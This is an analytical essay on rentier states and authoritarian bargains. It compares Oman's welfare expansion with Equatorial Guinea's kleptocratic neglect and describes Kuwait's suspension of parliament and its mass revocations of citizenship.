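# Rentier states and the authoritarian bargain as analogues for material comfort without power

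## Rentier states, authoritarian bargains and what an income measure counts

A rentier state gets most of its income from foreigners' payments for scarce assets, above all oil, and collects little tax from its own people. Several such states around the Persian Gulf give their citizens free or very cheap health care and schooling, and often a government job, but little or no political voice, meaning the power to choose, remove or constrain those who govern. Other authoritarian governments have raised living standards through rapid economic growth. Political scientists describe both cases as an authoritarian bargain, a supposed exchange in which citizens accept exclusion from politics in return for material benefits.

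Ranking countries by income or consumption alone treats two societies with equal consumption as equally well off, even if only one of them lets people choose their rulers. Whether that is a mistake depends partly on values and partly on where the comfort comes from, because a benefit that depends on a ruler's calculations may not last as long as one that voters can defend.

### What makes a state a rentier state

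Rent, in economics, is income from owning a scarce asset beyond what it takes to keep the asset in use. If a barrel of oil costs $10 to extract, including a normal return on the equipment, and sells for $70, the other $60 is rent. That rent rises and falls with the world price, whatever anyone in the country does. *The Rentier State in the Arab World* (Beblawi 1987) cites Adam Smith's point that high wages and profits cause high prices, whereas high rent results from high prices.

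Early twentieth-century economists used "rentier state" for European countries that lent money abroad. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, credits the current meaning to Hossein Mahdavy, who in a 1970 essay on Iran applied the term to states that receive substantial rents from foreign individuals, companies or governments. Oil is only one source of these rents. Egypt, Jordan and Syria have variously earned them from pipeline crossings, transit fees and the Suez Canal.

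Beblawi and the political economist Giacomo Luciani developed the idea in *The Rentier State*, an Istituto Affari Internazionali book they edited together. Beblawi's version has four conditions. Rent must predominate in the economy, which Beblawi concedes is a matter of judgment. It must come from abroad, because rent that residents pay one another needs a productive economy at home to support it. Only a few people take part in generating it, while the majority distribute or spend it. The government must be its main recipient. A country that lives off tourism is therefore not a rentier state if most of its people work in tourism. The Arab oil states of the 1980s fitted the definition well. Oil brought in more than 90 per cent of their budget revenue and accounted for 60 to 80 per cent of measured output, but no more than 2 to 3 per cent of the labour force produced and distributed it.

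Luciani argued that a government that lives on domestic taxes has to care whether people work, invest and trade, because it grows richer only if the economy does, while a government with a foreign income only has to hand money out. *Towards a Theory of 'Late Rentierism' in the Arab States*, by Gray, quotes Luciani as saying that all such a government needs is "an expenditure policy". Gray thinks this exaggerates the freedom of such rulers. Since the 1990s the Gulf monarchies have faced growing populations, unemployment and Islamist opposition, and they have had to respond to what their societies want, though without giving up real power.

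### How rent may weaken demands for a say

Ross sorted the explanations in the case-study literature into three mechanisms. One, which Ross calls the rentier effect, works through the government's budget. A government with enough oil money can tax lightly or not at all, and people who pay little or no tax have less reason to demand an account of how rulers spend money. The argument draws on the history of England and France, where demands for representation grew out of the crown's attempts to raise taxes. Governments also use oil money to co-opt possible opponents with jobs, services or cash, and this spending can keep independent business classes and civic associations from forming.

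Middle East specialists disagree about the tax argument. John Waterbury saw little evidence that taxation in the region had ever produced demands for accountability; predatory taxes had set off revolts, especially in the countryside, but no pressure for democracy. But in her study of Jordan, Laurie Brand found that a fall in foreign aid and remittances in the 1980s led to stronger demands for political representation.

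Under Ross's repression effect, by contrast, people in oil states may want democracy as much as people anywhere, but their governments can afford the soldiers and police to stop them. During the oil boom of the 1990s, for example, the government of the Republic of Congo built up its army and trained a special presidential guard. Rulers may arm out of self-interest, or because oil under an ethnic minority's land sets off a conflict over who owns it.

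The modernisation effect works through social change rather than through the actions of the state. The theory behind it holds that growth leads to democracy because people get more schooling, which makes them better at organising, and move into specialised jobs, which gives them bargaining power against elites. Oil income need not change anyone's schooling or work, so a country can become rich without developing the kind of public that pressed for the vote elsewhere.

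All three mechanisms can operate at once. People might not protest because they are content with low taxes and good services, because they fear the police, or because they lack organisations through which to complain. Political calm in an oil state is therefore weak evidence that its people accept the arrangement. Scholars still dispute how far oil has these effects across countries, although *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2015) finds strong evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments more durable.

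### The authoritarian bargain as a model

Desai, Olofsgård and Yousef (2009), in *The Logic of Authoritarian Bargains*, turned the idea into a small game between a ruler and a representative citizen. The ruler controls rents R and chooses two things: S, the total sum to hand over to N citizens, and x, the government's policy. A policy closer to what citizens prefer stands for more political influence. Left alone, the ruler would keep all the rents and set policy at the ruler's own favourite, x_d. The restraint is the threat of an uprising, which succeeds with probability p. If it succeeds, citizens take the rents and get their own favourite policy, to which the model assigns a value of 1. If it fails, they get no transfers and live under x_d. They accept the ruler's offer only if

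u(S/N) + v(x) ≥ p[u(R/N) + 1] + (1 − p)v(x_d)

where u is the value of money to a citizen and v the value of policy. The left side is life under the bargain and the right side is the average result of revolt.

Offering more than this minimum would leave the ruler worse off, so citizens get exactly what a revolt would be worth to them. If p were zero, the ruler's best offer would be no transfers and the policy x_d. In the model, oil determines how much there is to share, and the ruler shares it only because of the threat of revolt.

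A fall in revenue has two effects. It leaves less to gain from a successful revolt, which lets the ruler give citizens less money and less influence. It also makes each dollar more valuable to the ruler, who would then rather give up influence than cash. Both effects reduce transfers. Citizens gain political influence only where the second effect outweighs the first, and in that case the political system partly opens as the welfare state shrinks.

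To test this, Desai and colleagues used data on 80 non-democratic states between 1975 and 1999, with non-tax government revenue as a proxy for rents. States with 10 per cent more of this revenue spent about 2 per cent more per person on welfare. They also allowed very slightly fewer political rights. A doubling of the revenue went with a drop of roughly 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. When Desai and colleagues controlled for fixed differences between countries, the link with welfare spending more than halved and the link with political rights was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The evidence is therefore stronger on how richer and poorer autocracies differ than on what one autocracy does when its income changes.

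The model predicts that rulers in greater danger will offer more political rights and more welfare spending, but unstable regimes allowed more rights and spent less on welfare. Perhaps a state close to collapse has no money to give. Gray also notes that Gulf politics became more pluralistic during the oil boom of the 2000s, even though revenue was rising. The model can accommodate this, since more revenue to capture makes revolt more tempting, but a model that allows pluralism to either grow or shrink as revenue rises is a poor guide to what a particular ruler will do next.

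The word "bargain" can also mislead by suggesting that citizens agreed to the arrangement. Desai and colleagues call it implicit, and most citizens of these states were never asked. Beblawi traces the Gulf practice of sharing oil wealth to a decision by one man, Sheikh Abdullah al-Salim of Kuwait, who wanted to give notable families a stake in the new state. In the model, citizens can decline the offer only by rebelling and risking everything, so those who accept it have not consented in the way that a party to a contract does. The term is still useful for describing the pattern of benefits and exclusion.

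### Bargains paid for by growth

Authoritarian governments can also exchange benefits for political support without oil wealth. For many years Mexico's ruling party gave organised labour benefits, and the unions in turn supported its restrictions on political freedom. South Korea's rulers came to similar understandings with the country's large conglomerates. Governments of this kind depend on what political scientists call performance legitimacy, which means that people accept them because they deliver growth, order and services, not because anyone chose them. Oil monarchies may have this legitimacy too, but the two kinds of government differ in what happens if people withdraw their effort.

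A government that depends on economic growth needs its workers and investors. A strike or a halt in investment cuts output, and with it the taxes and jobs that support the government's standing. This gives people economic leverage, the influence they have because rulers or employers need their work, taxes or military service. In a rentier state, most citizens have far less of it. Beblawi describes civil servants who saw their main duty as being in the office during working hours. If they had all stayed home, the oil would have kept flowing. The small oil workforce is an exception, because a strike there would cut government revenue at once. Leverage does not replace voice, and Mexican and Korean workers had little voice for decades. But leverage gives a ruler a reason other than fear of revolt to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably satisfied.

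### What GDP and consumption leave out

Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the value of everything a country produces in a year, whether or not it makes anyone better off. In *GDP in the Future*, Kroese (2024) gives the example of $100 spent on concert tickets and $100 spent on a lawsuit, which add the same amount. GDP also treats the sale of oil as production and ignores the fact that the country now has less oil. The latest international accounting rules count depletion as a cost of production (United Nations, 2025), which corrects the net measures but leaves GDP unchanged. GDP per person gives a particularly poor picture of a rentier state, because the money goes to the government first and the average is the same whether the ruler builds clinics or palaces. Simon Kuznets, one of the founders of national income accounting, warned long ago against inferring welfare from such figures (UN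 High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, *Counting What Counts*, 2026).

Household consumption better reflects how people live, especially if statisticians add the schooling and health care that the state provides free. It would at least separate spending on clinics from spending on palaces. But the United Nations' *National accounts and its contribution to measuring well-being and sustainability* treats consumption as only one aspect of well-being. Others include what people get outside the market, such as unpaid care at home, and capabilities, the economist Amartya Sen's term for the freedom and possibilities people have to satisfy their needs. If political voice fits any of these aspects, it is capabilities, and a total of goods and services does not measure it. The expert group therefore proposes a dashboard of 31 indicators that covers human rights and the quality of institutions as well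 as material conditions.

In the notation of the model above, a consumption measure records S/N and leaves out v(x). A ruler who allows citizens less influence has to pay them more to keep them from revolting, so for a given threat, higher consumption can result from a more closed political system. If a citizen's welfare is simply consumption plus influence, people are equally well off in a country that offers 8 and 2 and in one that offers 5 and 5, but a consumption index puts the first country 60 per cent ahead. If consumption there fell from 8 to 7, its people would be worse off than those in the second country, but the index would still put them 40 per cent ahead.

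### Three ways to misrank a society

A measure misranks two societies when it places the one that is worse for its people above the other. To judge which is worse, we first need a standard that someone has stated and defended. Critics of income rankings of oil states have at least three in mind.

Some hold that voice matters in itself, so that people who helped choose their laws have something that people given the same good laws by a ruler lack. The model does not capture this, because its citizens value influence only for the policies it brings. Someone who thinks welfare consists entirely of how people's lives feel to them will reject this view. Data cannot settle that disagreement, but they can show whether people care about having a voice. Desai and colleagues cite survey research by MacCulloch and Pezzini in which support for revolutionary action fell with both faster growth and political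 liberalisation, and liberalisation did more for a regime's legitimacy. That suggests people put a substantial value on political freedom, though it does not show how much consumption they would give up for it.

A different objection is that comfort without a political voice is insecure, whether or not voting has intrinsic worth. A ruler who pays because of a threat today cannot credibly promise to go on paying once the threat has passed, and citizens without courts, parties or elections cannot hold the ruler to that promise. If two countries had identical consumption, but one had a 3 per cent chance each year of its government permanently halving transfers, the chance of a cut there over thirty years would be about 60 per cent. An annual measure of consumption would still be the same for both countries until the cut happened. The claim that such comfort is insecure is empirical and could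 be false. The objection would be much weaker if authoritarian oil states protected living standards through price crashes as reliably as democracies do.

An income measure may also mislead because of whom it counts. Beblawi describes the *kafil*, a Gulf national who lets foreigners practise a trade under his name and takes a share of the proceeds. Citizenship becomes a financial asset. During a stock market boom in Kuwait, citizens who had no interest in the shares the government had allotted them sold the rights to others, using their citizenship certificates as proof. If a measure covers only citizens, it counts the sponsor's fee as income but leaves out the worker who paid it. A single average for all residents includes the worker but hides the gap between worker and sponsor. Giving citizens the vote would not by itself fix this, since an electorate of sponsors might well vote to keep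 the fees.

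## Oman and Equatorial Guinea: why similar oil income produced welfare in one and neglect in the other

Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar oil wealth and were similarly undemocratic, but their public services differed greatly. Between 1995 and 2014, each received just over $8,000 per person a year in natural resource rents. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and both had long-serving rulers. Sultan Qaboos ruled Oman from 1970 until his death in 2020, and President Teodoro Obiang has ruled Equatorial Guinea since 1979. In *From Rents to Welfare*, Eibl and Hertog (2023) use the pair to ask why only some oil-rich rulers are generous. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, when the Middle Eastern average was 32. In Equatorial Guinea it fell from 263 to 109, still above the sub-Saharan average of 89.

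The two countries match less closely than these figures suggest. Oman had oil from the mid-1960s, but Equatorial Guinea discovered its oil only in 1991, so it had no oil wealth to spend for half of the period from 1971 to 2010. Its rents per person are also uncertain because population estimates differ. The output figures for 2012 in Human Rights Watch's *"Manna From Heaven"?* (2017) imply a population of under 800,000, but the poverty counts for 2022 in the World Bank's *Poverty & Equity Brief* (2025) imply about 1.8 million. If the true number was already well above 800,000 during the boom, Equatorial Guinea had less money per person than Oman. But the two governments also spent enormously different shares of their budgets on schools and clinics, and neither problem affects that comparison.

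### How Oman changed course

When oil was discovered, most Omanis could not read and the country had almost no infrastructure. Qaboos's father, Sultan Said, was determined to stay out of debt and refused to share the new income. He usually stalled the few health and education projects he had started, which annoyed his British advisers. They had great influence because Oman was a British protectorate until 1971. Said also saw education as a political threat, and told British diplomats that they had lost India because they had educated its people.

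In 1965 the Dhofar Liberation Front, a leftist and nationalist group, began a rebellion in the southern region of Dhofar. The rebels' main grievance was that Oman remained undeveloped while its oil income grew and living standards rose in neighbouring Gulf countries. Hunger, oppression and the promise of progress mattered more to ordinary members than Marxist ideology. In 1968 the group became openly Marxist, renamed itself the Popular Front for the Liberation of the Occupied Arabian Gulf, and set out to overthrow the governments of all of Oman and the neighbouring sheikhdoms. Said allocated 75 per cent of that year's budget to defence, 1.3 per cent to health and 0.8 per cent to education.

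Others in the regime thought this was a mistake. The interior minister told British diplomats in August 1968 that the country needed to develop much faster. Qaboos had complained privately that his father was cut off from the people. In 1969 a second, more urban movement began to organise discontented young Omanis outside Dhofar, and by the end of the year the British consul general doubted that Said could survive beyond 1971. The Dhofar rebels seemed to be winning in the first half of 1970. Then the urban movement attacked the armed forces in the Omani heartland, and in July Qaboos and his British backers deposed the sultan.

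Within days Qaboos decided to provide schools, health facilities and water distribution. Total government spending more than doubled by 1971, from 20.6 million rials to 46 million, and rose by another 70 per cent in 1972. Oil income was growing so fast that spending in 1971 was still only 92 per cent of revenue. The number of pupils rose from 750 in June 1970 to 10,000 by the end of the year. Between 1970 and 1973, the number of schools rose from 3 to 68 and the number of clinics from 13 to 29.

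Qaboos could fund both schools and soldiers. In 1975 he spent more than 500 million rials, 45 per cent of it on defence and security. Iran sent military help from late 1972, and by 1976 government forces had defeated the Dhofar rebels and suppressed the networks elsewhere. According to British dispatches, the new civilian government split the rebels as early as 1970, but the war effort was so large that it is hard to tell how much the clinics contributed to their defeat.

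Oil money by itself does not make a ruler generous, since Said had several years of it and spent almost nothing on welfare. Oman's history does not quite show that a threat makes a ruler generous either, because Said faced the rebellion for five years and did not change his mind. The rebellion instead led others in the regime to replace him with Qaboos, who had criticised his father's neglect as early as 1966 and might have spent more in any case. Eibl and Hertog reply that British records show Qaboos linking rapid development to the stability of his rule, and that diplomats would have complained about him, as they had about his father, if he had been reluctant to develop the country. They accept that British influence and the family rivalry make Oman unusual. But other Arabian monarchies also expanded welfare quickly after similar unrest, including some with no colonial presence and no palace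 coup.

### Two theories and the condition that divides them

Political scientists had two contradictory accounts of what autocrats do with oil money. In rentier state theory, rulers almost automatically use it to buy off the population. Formal models by Daron Acemoglu, James Robinson and others predict that rulers will neglect the population. A ruler who does not depend on taxes gains little from a healthy and educated workforce, and educated people are better at organising against the government. Said made the second point in his remark about India.

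Statistical studies reached different conclusions about whether resource wealth helps or harms human development. Most found that resource rents go with worse health and education, but most of those compared countries at the same level of GDP per person. Oil raises GDP, sometimes drastically, so these studies compared countries whose GDP had recently risen because of oil with countries that had become rich in other ways and were therefore likely to have better schools and hospitals. The few studies that adjusted only for conditions before the oil found that resources improved human development. An oil state can therefore have worse health and education than other countries at its income level, but better than it would have had without oil.

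Eibl and Hertog's own theory assumes that rulers want above all to stay in power and, after that, to keep as much of the rent as they can. Without a serious threat, such rulers enrich a small circle and neglect everyone else. If an organised movement with mass support tries to take over the central government, they can repress it, but soldiers may defect and the fighting may spread. They can also open up the political system, but then they lose control over policy. Rulers with oil income have a better option, because they can win over the movement's supporters with public services without taxing the rich or cutting the army. A ruler without oil has to find the money elsewhere, and is more likely to rely on repression alone.

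Other kinds of trouble should not have this effect. Unorganised riots soon pass, and a ruler can pay off rival princes or generals individually. Separatists mostly want to govern themselves, which better clinics across the country will not give them, and governments often punish their regions by withdrawing services. As in the model of Desai and colleagues, the ruler in this theory pays only because a revolt might succeed. Eibl and Hertog add that public services must be able to defuse the threat.

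### The evidence from other countries

Eibl and Hertog tested whether the argument holds outside Oman using worldwide data from 1950 onwards. They measured threats using Varieties of Democracy, a dataset based largely on country experts' judgments. It rates, from 0 to 4, the activity of movements that have a mass base, want to change the political system fundamentally and operate outside normal elections. Eibl and Hertog treated a country as threatened from the first year it scored at least 3, the level at which such movements pose a substantial threat to the regime, and in all later years. They classed leftist, rightist and religious movements as seeking central power and grouped separatist and autonomist movements separately. They counted a country as oil-rich if it had consistently received at least $500 per person in oil rents and had begun production before 2000.

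Nobody can observe how a threatened country would have developed without the threat. The main method, called generalised synthetic control, estimates it. The researchers first use the unthreatened countries to find trends that many countries share, such as a general rise in school attendance. They then look at each threatened country's record before the threat, over at least ten years, to see how closely it followed each trend. Projecting those trends forward gives an imaginary version of the country in which no threat arose, and the gap between the real country and the imaginary one is the estimated effect. The underlying equation is

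Y_it = δ_it T_it + x_it′β + λ_i′f_t + ε_it

where Y_it is the outcome in country i in year t, and T_it is 1 once the threat has begun and 0 before. The term x_it stands for measured conditions such as urbanisation and war, and β for their influence. The shared trends are f_t, λ_i is the country's sensitivity to them, and ε_it is random variation. The effect of the threat is δ_it.

The table gives the average effects that *From Rents to Welfare* reports. Enrolment is in percentage points, equality of access is on a scale from 0 to 4, and "n.s." marks results not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

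| Country and type of movement | Secondary enrolment | Primary enrolment | Equal access to health care | Equal access to education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil-rich, seeking central power | +15.0 | +9.7 | +0.25 | +0.22 |
| Oil-poor, seeking central power | −0.5 (n.s.) | −5.9 | −0.01 (n.s.) | −0.09 (n.s.) |
| Oil-rich, separatist | +0.4 (n.s.) | −8.9 | +0.06 (n.s.) | +0.36 |
| Oil-poor, separatist | −5.5 | +11.5 | +0.05 (n.s.) | −0.12 |

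Only oil-rich countries with a movement seeking central power improved on all four measures. Over the fifteen years after the threat appeared, their secondary enrolment was on average about 15 percentage points higher than the method predicts it would have been without one. This effect is large but comes from only nine threatened countries. The gains in equal access are modest, at about a quarter of a point. Some of the other results do not fit the theory well. Access to education improved more in oil-rich states that faced separatists than in those that faced a bid for central power, although that result comes from just five countries. The results for primary enrolment are mixed, and Eibl and Hertog trust them least, partly because even poor countries have found it easy to get nearly all children into primary school.

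The second method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in countries where a threat arose with the change over the same years in countries without one, and lets the effect vary with oil income. Here too, threats to the central government improved secondary enrolment and equal access only where oil rents were higher, and the pattern for primary enrolment was unclear. The coefficients imply that at $8,000 of rent per person, the level of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, a threat raises secondary enrolment by about 8 points. The two methods average over different countries, so their figures need not agree, but the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

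The main findings also held when Eibl and Hertog excluded the Middle East and North Africa, which suggests that the Gulf monarchies alone do not produce them. But the findings applied only to leftist movements. Religious and fascist movements had no clear effect, perhaps because they demand less redistribution, though there were too few cases to be confident. Eibl and Hertog also did not find the pattern when they replaced oil rents with mineral rents and foreign aid. These sums are usually much smaller, so the result may be weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that any unearned government income would have the same effect.

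A more basic difficulty is that threats do not arise at random. People may join a revolutionary movement because services are bad, or because oil makes the government worth capturing. Eibl and Hertog checked that threatened countries were on similar paths to their synthetic versions before the threats began, and that no effect appeared when the threats were dated two years early. These checks make other explanations less likely but cannot exclude them. Nor did they test whether oil-rich rulers who face no threat provide less welfare than rulers without oil. The global evidence therefore supports the theory's account of places like Oman much better than its account of places like Equatorial Guinea.

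### Where Equatorial Guinea's money went

Before Equatorial Guinea discovered oil, its income was $330 per person. Income per person peaked in 2012 at $24,304, comparable to that of many industrialised countries. Obiang repeatedly promised to put health and education first, but Human Rights Watch found from International Monetary Fund (IMF) data that his government spent 3 per cent of its 2011 budget on education and less than 2 per cent on health. Forty-five other countries in the same income range spent at least four times as much on the two together. In that respect the budget was rather like Said's in 1968.

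The government did spend the money, and some of the results were useful. It spent 82 per cent of the 2011 budget on infrastructure, and the country gained more than 2,000 kilometres of roads, five airports and eight ports. Obiang defended the spending as groundwork for a modern economy, but the IMF found high costs, waste and pressure for prestige projects, the largest of which was a new capital in the jungle. Much of the small health budget went to two modern hospitals whose fees ordinary people could not afford. Doctors, nurses and patients told Human Rights Watch that the general hospital in Malabo regularly turned away people who could not pay in advance.

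Construction also let officials enrich themselves. Companies wholly or partly owned by the president, his relatives or senior officials won large public contracts, and some businesspeople alleged that officials had encouraged them to inflate their bids and hand back part of the money. In 2004 a United States Senate investigation into Riggs Bank in Washington found that millions of dollars had moved from accounts holding the country's oil wealth to accounts the president was believed to control. A French court later convicted the president's son, who is also vice president, of laundering more than $120 million, according to Saadoun of Human Rights Watch. The son still has considerable influence over the oil. Africa Intelligence's *Teodorin Obiang chooses unknown trader to sell state-owned GEPetrol's crude* (2026) describes him replacing a Chinese partner with a new trading firm from Singapore.

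Political scientists call this kind of rule kleptocracy, in which those in power use the state to take public wealth for themselves. It helps explain both how little reached the public and what the government bought, since an official can take a cut of a contract for a road or a ministry building much more easily than of a nurse's wages.

It is harder to say why nobody forced Obiang to change course. Eibl and Hertog's theory implies that no mass movement ever came close enough to taking power to force him to, but they mention Equatorial Guinea only to set up the puzzle and do not study its opposition. The known facts about its politics are at least consistent with their theory. The ruling party holds nearly all the seats in parliament and local councils, and the official result of the 2022 election gave Obiang 94.9 per cent of the vote, according to the World Bank's *Equatorial Guinea* overview.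 Human Rights Watch withheld the names of some interviewees because they risked reprisals.

Oil may itself have made a revolt less likely by paying for the soldiers and favours described by Ross and in Paine's *Rethinking the Conflict "Resource Curse"* (2016). If so, oil pays for generosity when a ruler feels threatened, but also makes such threats less likely. Other differences between the two countries could also matter. British advisers in Oman had pressed for schools and hospitals for years, while Obiang took over Equatorial Guinea just after eleven years of brutal dictatorship. A comparison of two countries cannot separate these explanations.

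Even Equatorial Guinea's government sometimes gives way, as a recent dispute over fuel prices shows. It had promised to raise the subsidised price by 150 CFA francs a litre in 2025 and planned to compensate taxi drivers so that fares would stay the same. One of the country's two taxi drivers' groups said it would raise fares anyway. The government postponed and halved the increase, according to the IMF's *Republic of Equatorial Guinea Third Review Under the Staff-Monitored Program* (2026). The concession was small, but it went to people who were organised and could cause trouble for everyone else.

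Equatorial Guinea's oil is now running down. *Equatorial Guinea Explained 2026* (Diarra, 2026) reported that output was still falling in October 2026, with Obiang still in office. The IMF estimates that the economy shrank by 6.4 per cent in 2025 and is now smaller than it was in 2005. The World Bank puts national income per person at $4,134 in 2024 (in 2015 dollars) and estimates that poverty rose from 58.1 per cent in 2022 to 61 per cent in 2025. Hydrocarbons still bring in about 86 per cent of government revenue but provide few jobs, according to a World Bank study covered by allAfrica.

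Those poverty rates use a line of $8.30 a day, which the World Bank applies to upper-middle-income countries. Only 8.8 per cent of people lived on less than $3 a day in 2022, so Eibl and Hertog exaggerate when they write that the vast majority live in abject poverty. The World Bank also finds that deaths of children under five have halved since the 2000s. But families have paid for much of this progress themselves. They devote nearly 10 per cent of their consumption to schooling and health, while public spending on both totals less than 2 per cent of GDP.

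GDP per person was a poor guide to living conditions in Equatorial Guinea during the boom. Human Rights Watch noted in its 2017 report that the country's income per person was more than five times that of Ghana or Zambia, but its score on the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines income with health and education, was close to theirs. A good survey of household consumption would have revealed much of this gap between income and living conditions without reference to political rights, though a fair comparison with Oman would also have to count Oman's free schooling.

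### Influence without votes

In 1970 Omanis could not vote the sultan out and, like most people in rentier states, had little economic leverage over him. But enough of them were willing to fight that people close to the sultan thought the monarchy might fall. Their capacity to revolt got them schools and clinics that they had not won through votes or strikes. A society without political voice can therefore still have the power to make its ruler provide for it.

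Revolt is a destructive and crude way to obtain welfare, though. The war in Dhofar lasted more than ten years, and afterward Qaboos still decided what people would receive. Voters, unlike most rebels, can ask for a better hospital without trying to bring down the state. Eibl and Hertog also found that physical repression increased after threats of every type, in oil-rich and oil-poor countries alike, so rulers who provide more welfare under pressure tend to use more force as well.

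Oman's government has continued to provide generous services long after the rebellion, even though leftist movements had virtually disappeared from the country by the late 1970s. This counts against the simple version of the worry that a ruler will stop funding welfare as soon as the danger has passed. Eibl and Hertog argue that welfare programmes are hard to reverse, partly because cutting them would give opponents a cause to rally around. That would restrain a ruler less if opponents could no longer rally effectively, for example because automated security forces left them no chance of success.

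## Kuwait, Qatar and Saudi Arabia: how rulers have changed the terms

Since 2011, the rulers of Kuwait, Qatar and Saudi Arabia have openly changed the terms of the authoritarian bargain. These countries are a harder test of whether people without political control can rely on their benefits, which one durable welfare state, such as Oman's, does not show. The emir of Kuwait suspended the strongest parliament in the Gulf, and his government has withdrawn citizenship from tens of thousands of people. Saudi Arabia, which used to take almost no tax from its citizens, introduced a sales tax and then tripled it. Qatar held one national election for its advisory council and then abolished such elections.

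### What Kuwait's parliament could do

Kuwait's 1962 constitution let the emir, who comes from the Sabah family, appoint the prime minister, but it also allowed the fifty elected members of the National Assembly to question ministers in public, refuse to pass laws, and remove a minister by a majority vote of no confidence. Herb (2016), in *The Origins of Kuwait's National Assembly*, regards the no-confidence vote as the main difference between Kuwait and its neighbours. Oman also held reasonably fair elections, but its council could not remove ministers. Bahrain required a two-thirds majority, and the other Gulf monarchies had no such procedure. In the United Arab Emirates, the seven rulers chose who could vote.

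By 2016 the Assembly had never voted a minister out, but several had resigned because they expected to lose. In 2017 the emir dissolved the whole cabinet after members had spent hours questioning a minister from the ruling family, Sheikh Mohammed Abdullah al-Sabah, about alleged financial irregularities but before they could vote on him, as the Gulf specialist Kristian Coates Ulrichsen explained in World Politics Review's *Kuwait's Political Turmoil Spells Trouble for Economic Reforms*.

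The Assembly owed its existence largely to danger from abroad. Iraq threatened Kuwait at independence in 1961, and the ruling family needed its citizens' support. The family closed the Assembly in 1976 and again in 1986, and in 1990 replaced it with a much weaker council. Then Iraq invaded, and after the war the family restored the constitution under pressure from Kuwaitis and from the governments that had liberated the country. Other scholars credit Kuwait's strong merchant class, but Herb points out that in the early twentieth century steamers called more often at Dubai and at Manama, the capital of Bahrain, than at Kuwait, and neither place has a powerful parliament today.

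Most citizens of Kuwait and the Emirates live on state salaries. In 2008, 88 per cent of Emirati citizens worked in the public sector, according to Herb's *The Wages of Oil* (2014). About 20 per cent of Kuwaitis worked in the private sector, but the state paid part of many of their salaries. *A Nation of Bureaucrats* (Herb 2009) argues that Kuwait's parliament therefore reflected the interests of state employees. In the Emirates, where citizens had little voice, policy served capitalists, especially the ruling families, who wanted a diversified economy.

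Kuwaiti politicians defended benefits. In October 2013 the prime minister warned that the welfare state was "not viable", and a month later the government announced a review of $16 billion in annual subsidies (Azoulay 2014). When the Assembly approved higher electricity prices in 2016, it exempted citizens' homes. It also refused for years to renew a law that had allowed the government to borrow. In March 2025, ten months after the emir suspended parliament, the government enacted a new borrowing law by decree.

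Many Kuwaitis doubted that all this was good for the country. Herb reports a widespread perception that Kuwait's state was less efficient than those of Dubai and Qatar, because the Assembly could block the unelected cabinet but had no responsibility for governing. The Assembly also answered only to citizens. When their homes were exempted from a price rise, foreign residents, who had no vote, still had to pay it.

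### The suspension of parliament and the loss of citizenship

On 10 May 2024, weeks after an election, Emir Mishal al-Ahmad al-Sabah dissolved Kuwait's National Assembly, accusing members of abusing their position and obstructing the government. He suspended several articles of the constitution for up to four years, including the one that requires new elections within two months of a dissolution, and he and the cabinet took over the Assembly's powers. Herb had thought in 2016 that the Assembly would be hard to abolish after half a century of parliamentary life, because it had produced a political class that depended on elections and had become a source of national pride.

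Herb's history suggests why the Assembly was vulnerable. If the ruling family shared power because it feared Iraq, it had less reason to do so after Saddam Hussein fell in 2003. Its promise of a political voice was then no more binding than a promise of money. But the suspension came twenty-one years later, so the end of the Iraqi threat cannot explain the timing.

In 2024 Kuwait's government also began a sweeping review of citizenship files. It says its changes to the nationality rules are meant to prevent fraud and protect national identity. Since December 2024 the law has allowed officials to use "modern scientific methods", including DNA tests, to decide who is Kuwaiti. *Kuwait is stripping its people of citizenship at an unprecedented rate*, an article in New Lines Magazine, cites anonymous sources who said officials had taken some of the DNA samples by force.

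Estimates of how many people have lost Kuwaiti citizenship depend on who is counted. The Newsroom Initiative, an independent group that monitors decrees in Kuwait's official gazette, had recorded more than 71,000 cases by 15 April 2026. That is about 4.6 per cent of citizens, according to ADHRB's *Kuwait's citizenship law overhaul amid mass revocations and growing human rights concerns* (2026). People who got their nationality through a spouse, parent or grandparent can lose it too, and one Kuwaiti academic estimates the total affected at 250,000 to 300,000, which would be between a sixth and a fifth of Kuwait's roughly 1.5 million citizens. bne IntelliNews' *Kuwait citizenship purge tops 50,000 as new decree tightens revocation rules* (2026) gives a lower count of just over 50,000 since September 2024.

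Kuwait has continued to withdraw citizenship since April. In June the gazette named another 2,192 people without giving specific legal grounds, according to The National's *Kuwait revokes citizenship of more than 2000 people in latest crackdown* (2026). The billionaire Mahmoud Haidar was among 415 people who lost their citizenship in October, according to the same newspaper's *Kuwait revokes citizenship of 415 people in latest crackdown* (2026). Arab Times' *Kuwait Revokes Citizenship of 33 Individuals* (2026) reported a further 33 cases on 6 December.

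As many as two-thirds of those affected are widows and divorced women who gave up another nationality to become Kuwaiti, because Kuwait forbids dual citizenship. According to Middle East Eye, losing Kuwaiti citizenship left them stateless and shut them out of schools, state employment, property ownership and health care. These are most of the benefits that the authoritarian bargain supposedly provides. There is no sign that most of these women had done anything political.

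The government has also used citizenship against its critics. Around 2014 it stripped several opposition members of theirs. More recently it revoked the citizenship of the family of Fawaz Al-Kathiri, a dissident, a week after the authorities seized their assets. The Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Kuwaiti citizenship revoked from family of political dissident Fawaz Al-Kathiri* cites a source close to the family as saying that the interior minister had threatened Al-Kathiri's father with this penalty five times if he did not silence his son. Such a threat affects many more people than those who lose their nationality, since anyone whose relatives depend on state salaries and hospitals has a reason to keep quiet.

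People can appeal to a Grievance Committee, but the government set it up, and Kuwaiti law treats nationality decisions as acts of sovereignty that the ordinary courts do not review. Women who had lost their citizenship received a year from June 2025 to show that they were recovering their former passport, according to the Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Citizens rights continue to deteriorate as government escalates stripping of nationality*. This is little help to a woman whose country of origin will not take her back.

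A working parliament might have slowed the campaign. Members could have questioned the interior minister and threatened to remove him. The pace of withdrawals rose sharply only in October 2024, five months after parliament was suspended. But members might not have wanted to intervene. The Assembly was open when the government stripped its opponents of citizenship in 2014, though the opposition was boycotting elections. Politicians elected by long-established families may also see newer citizens as competitors for houses and jobs.

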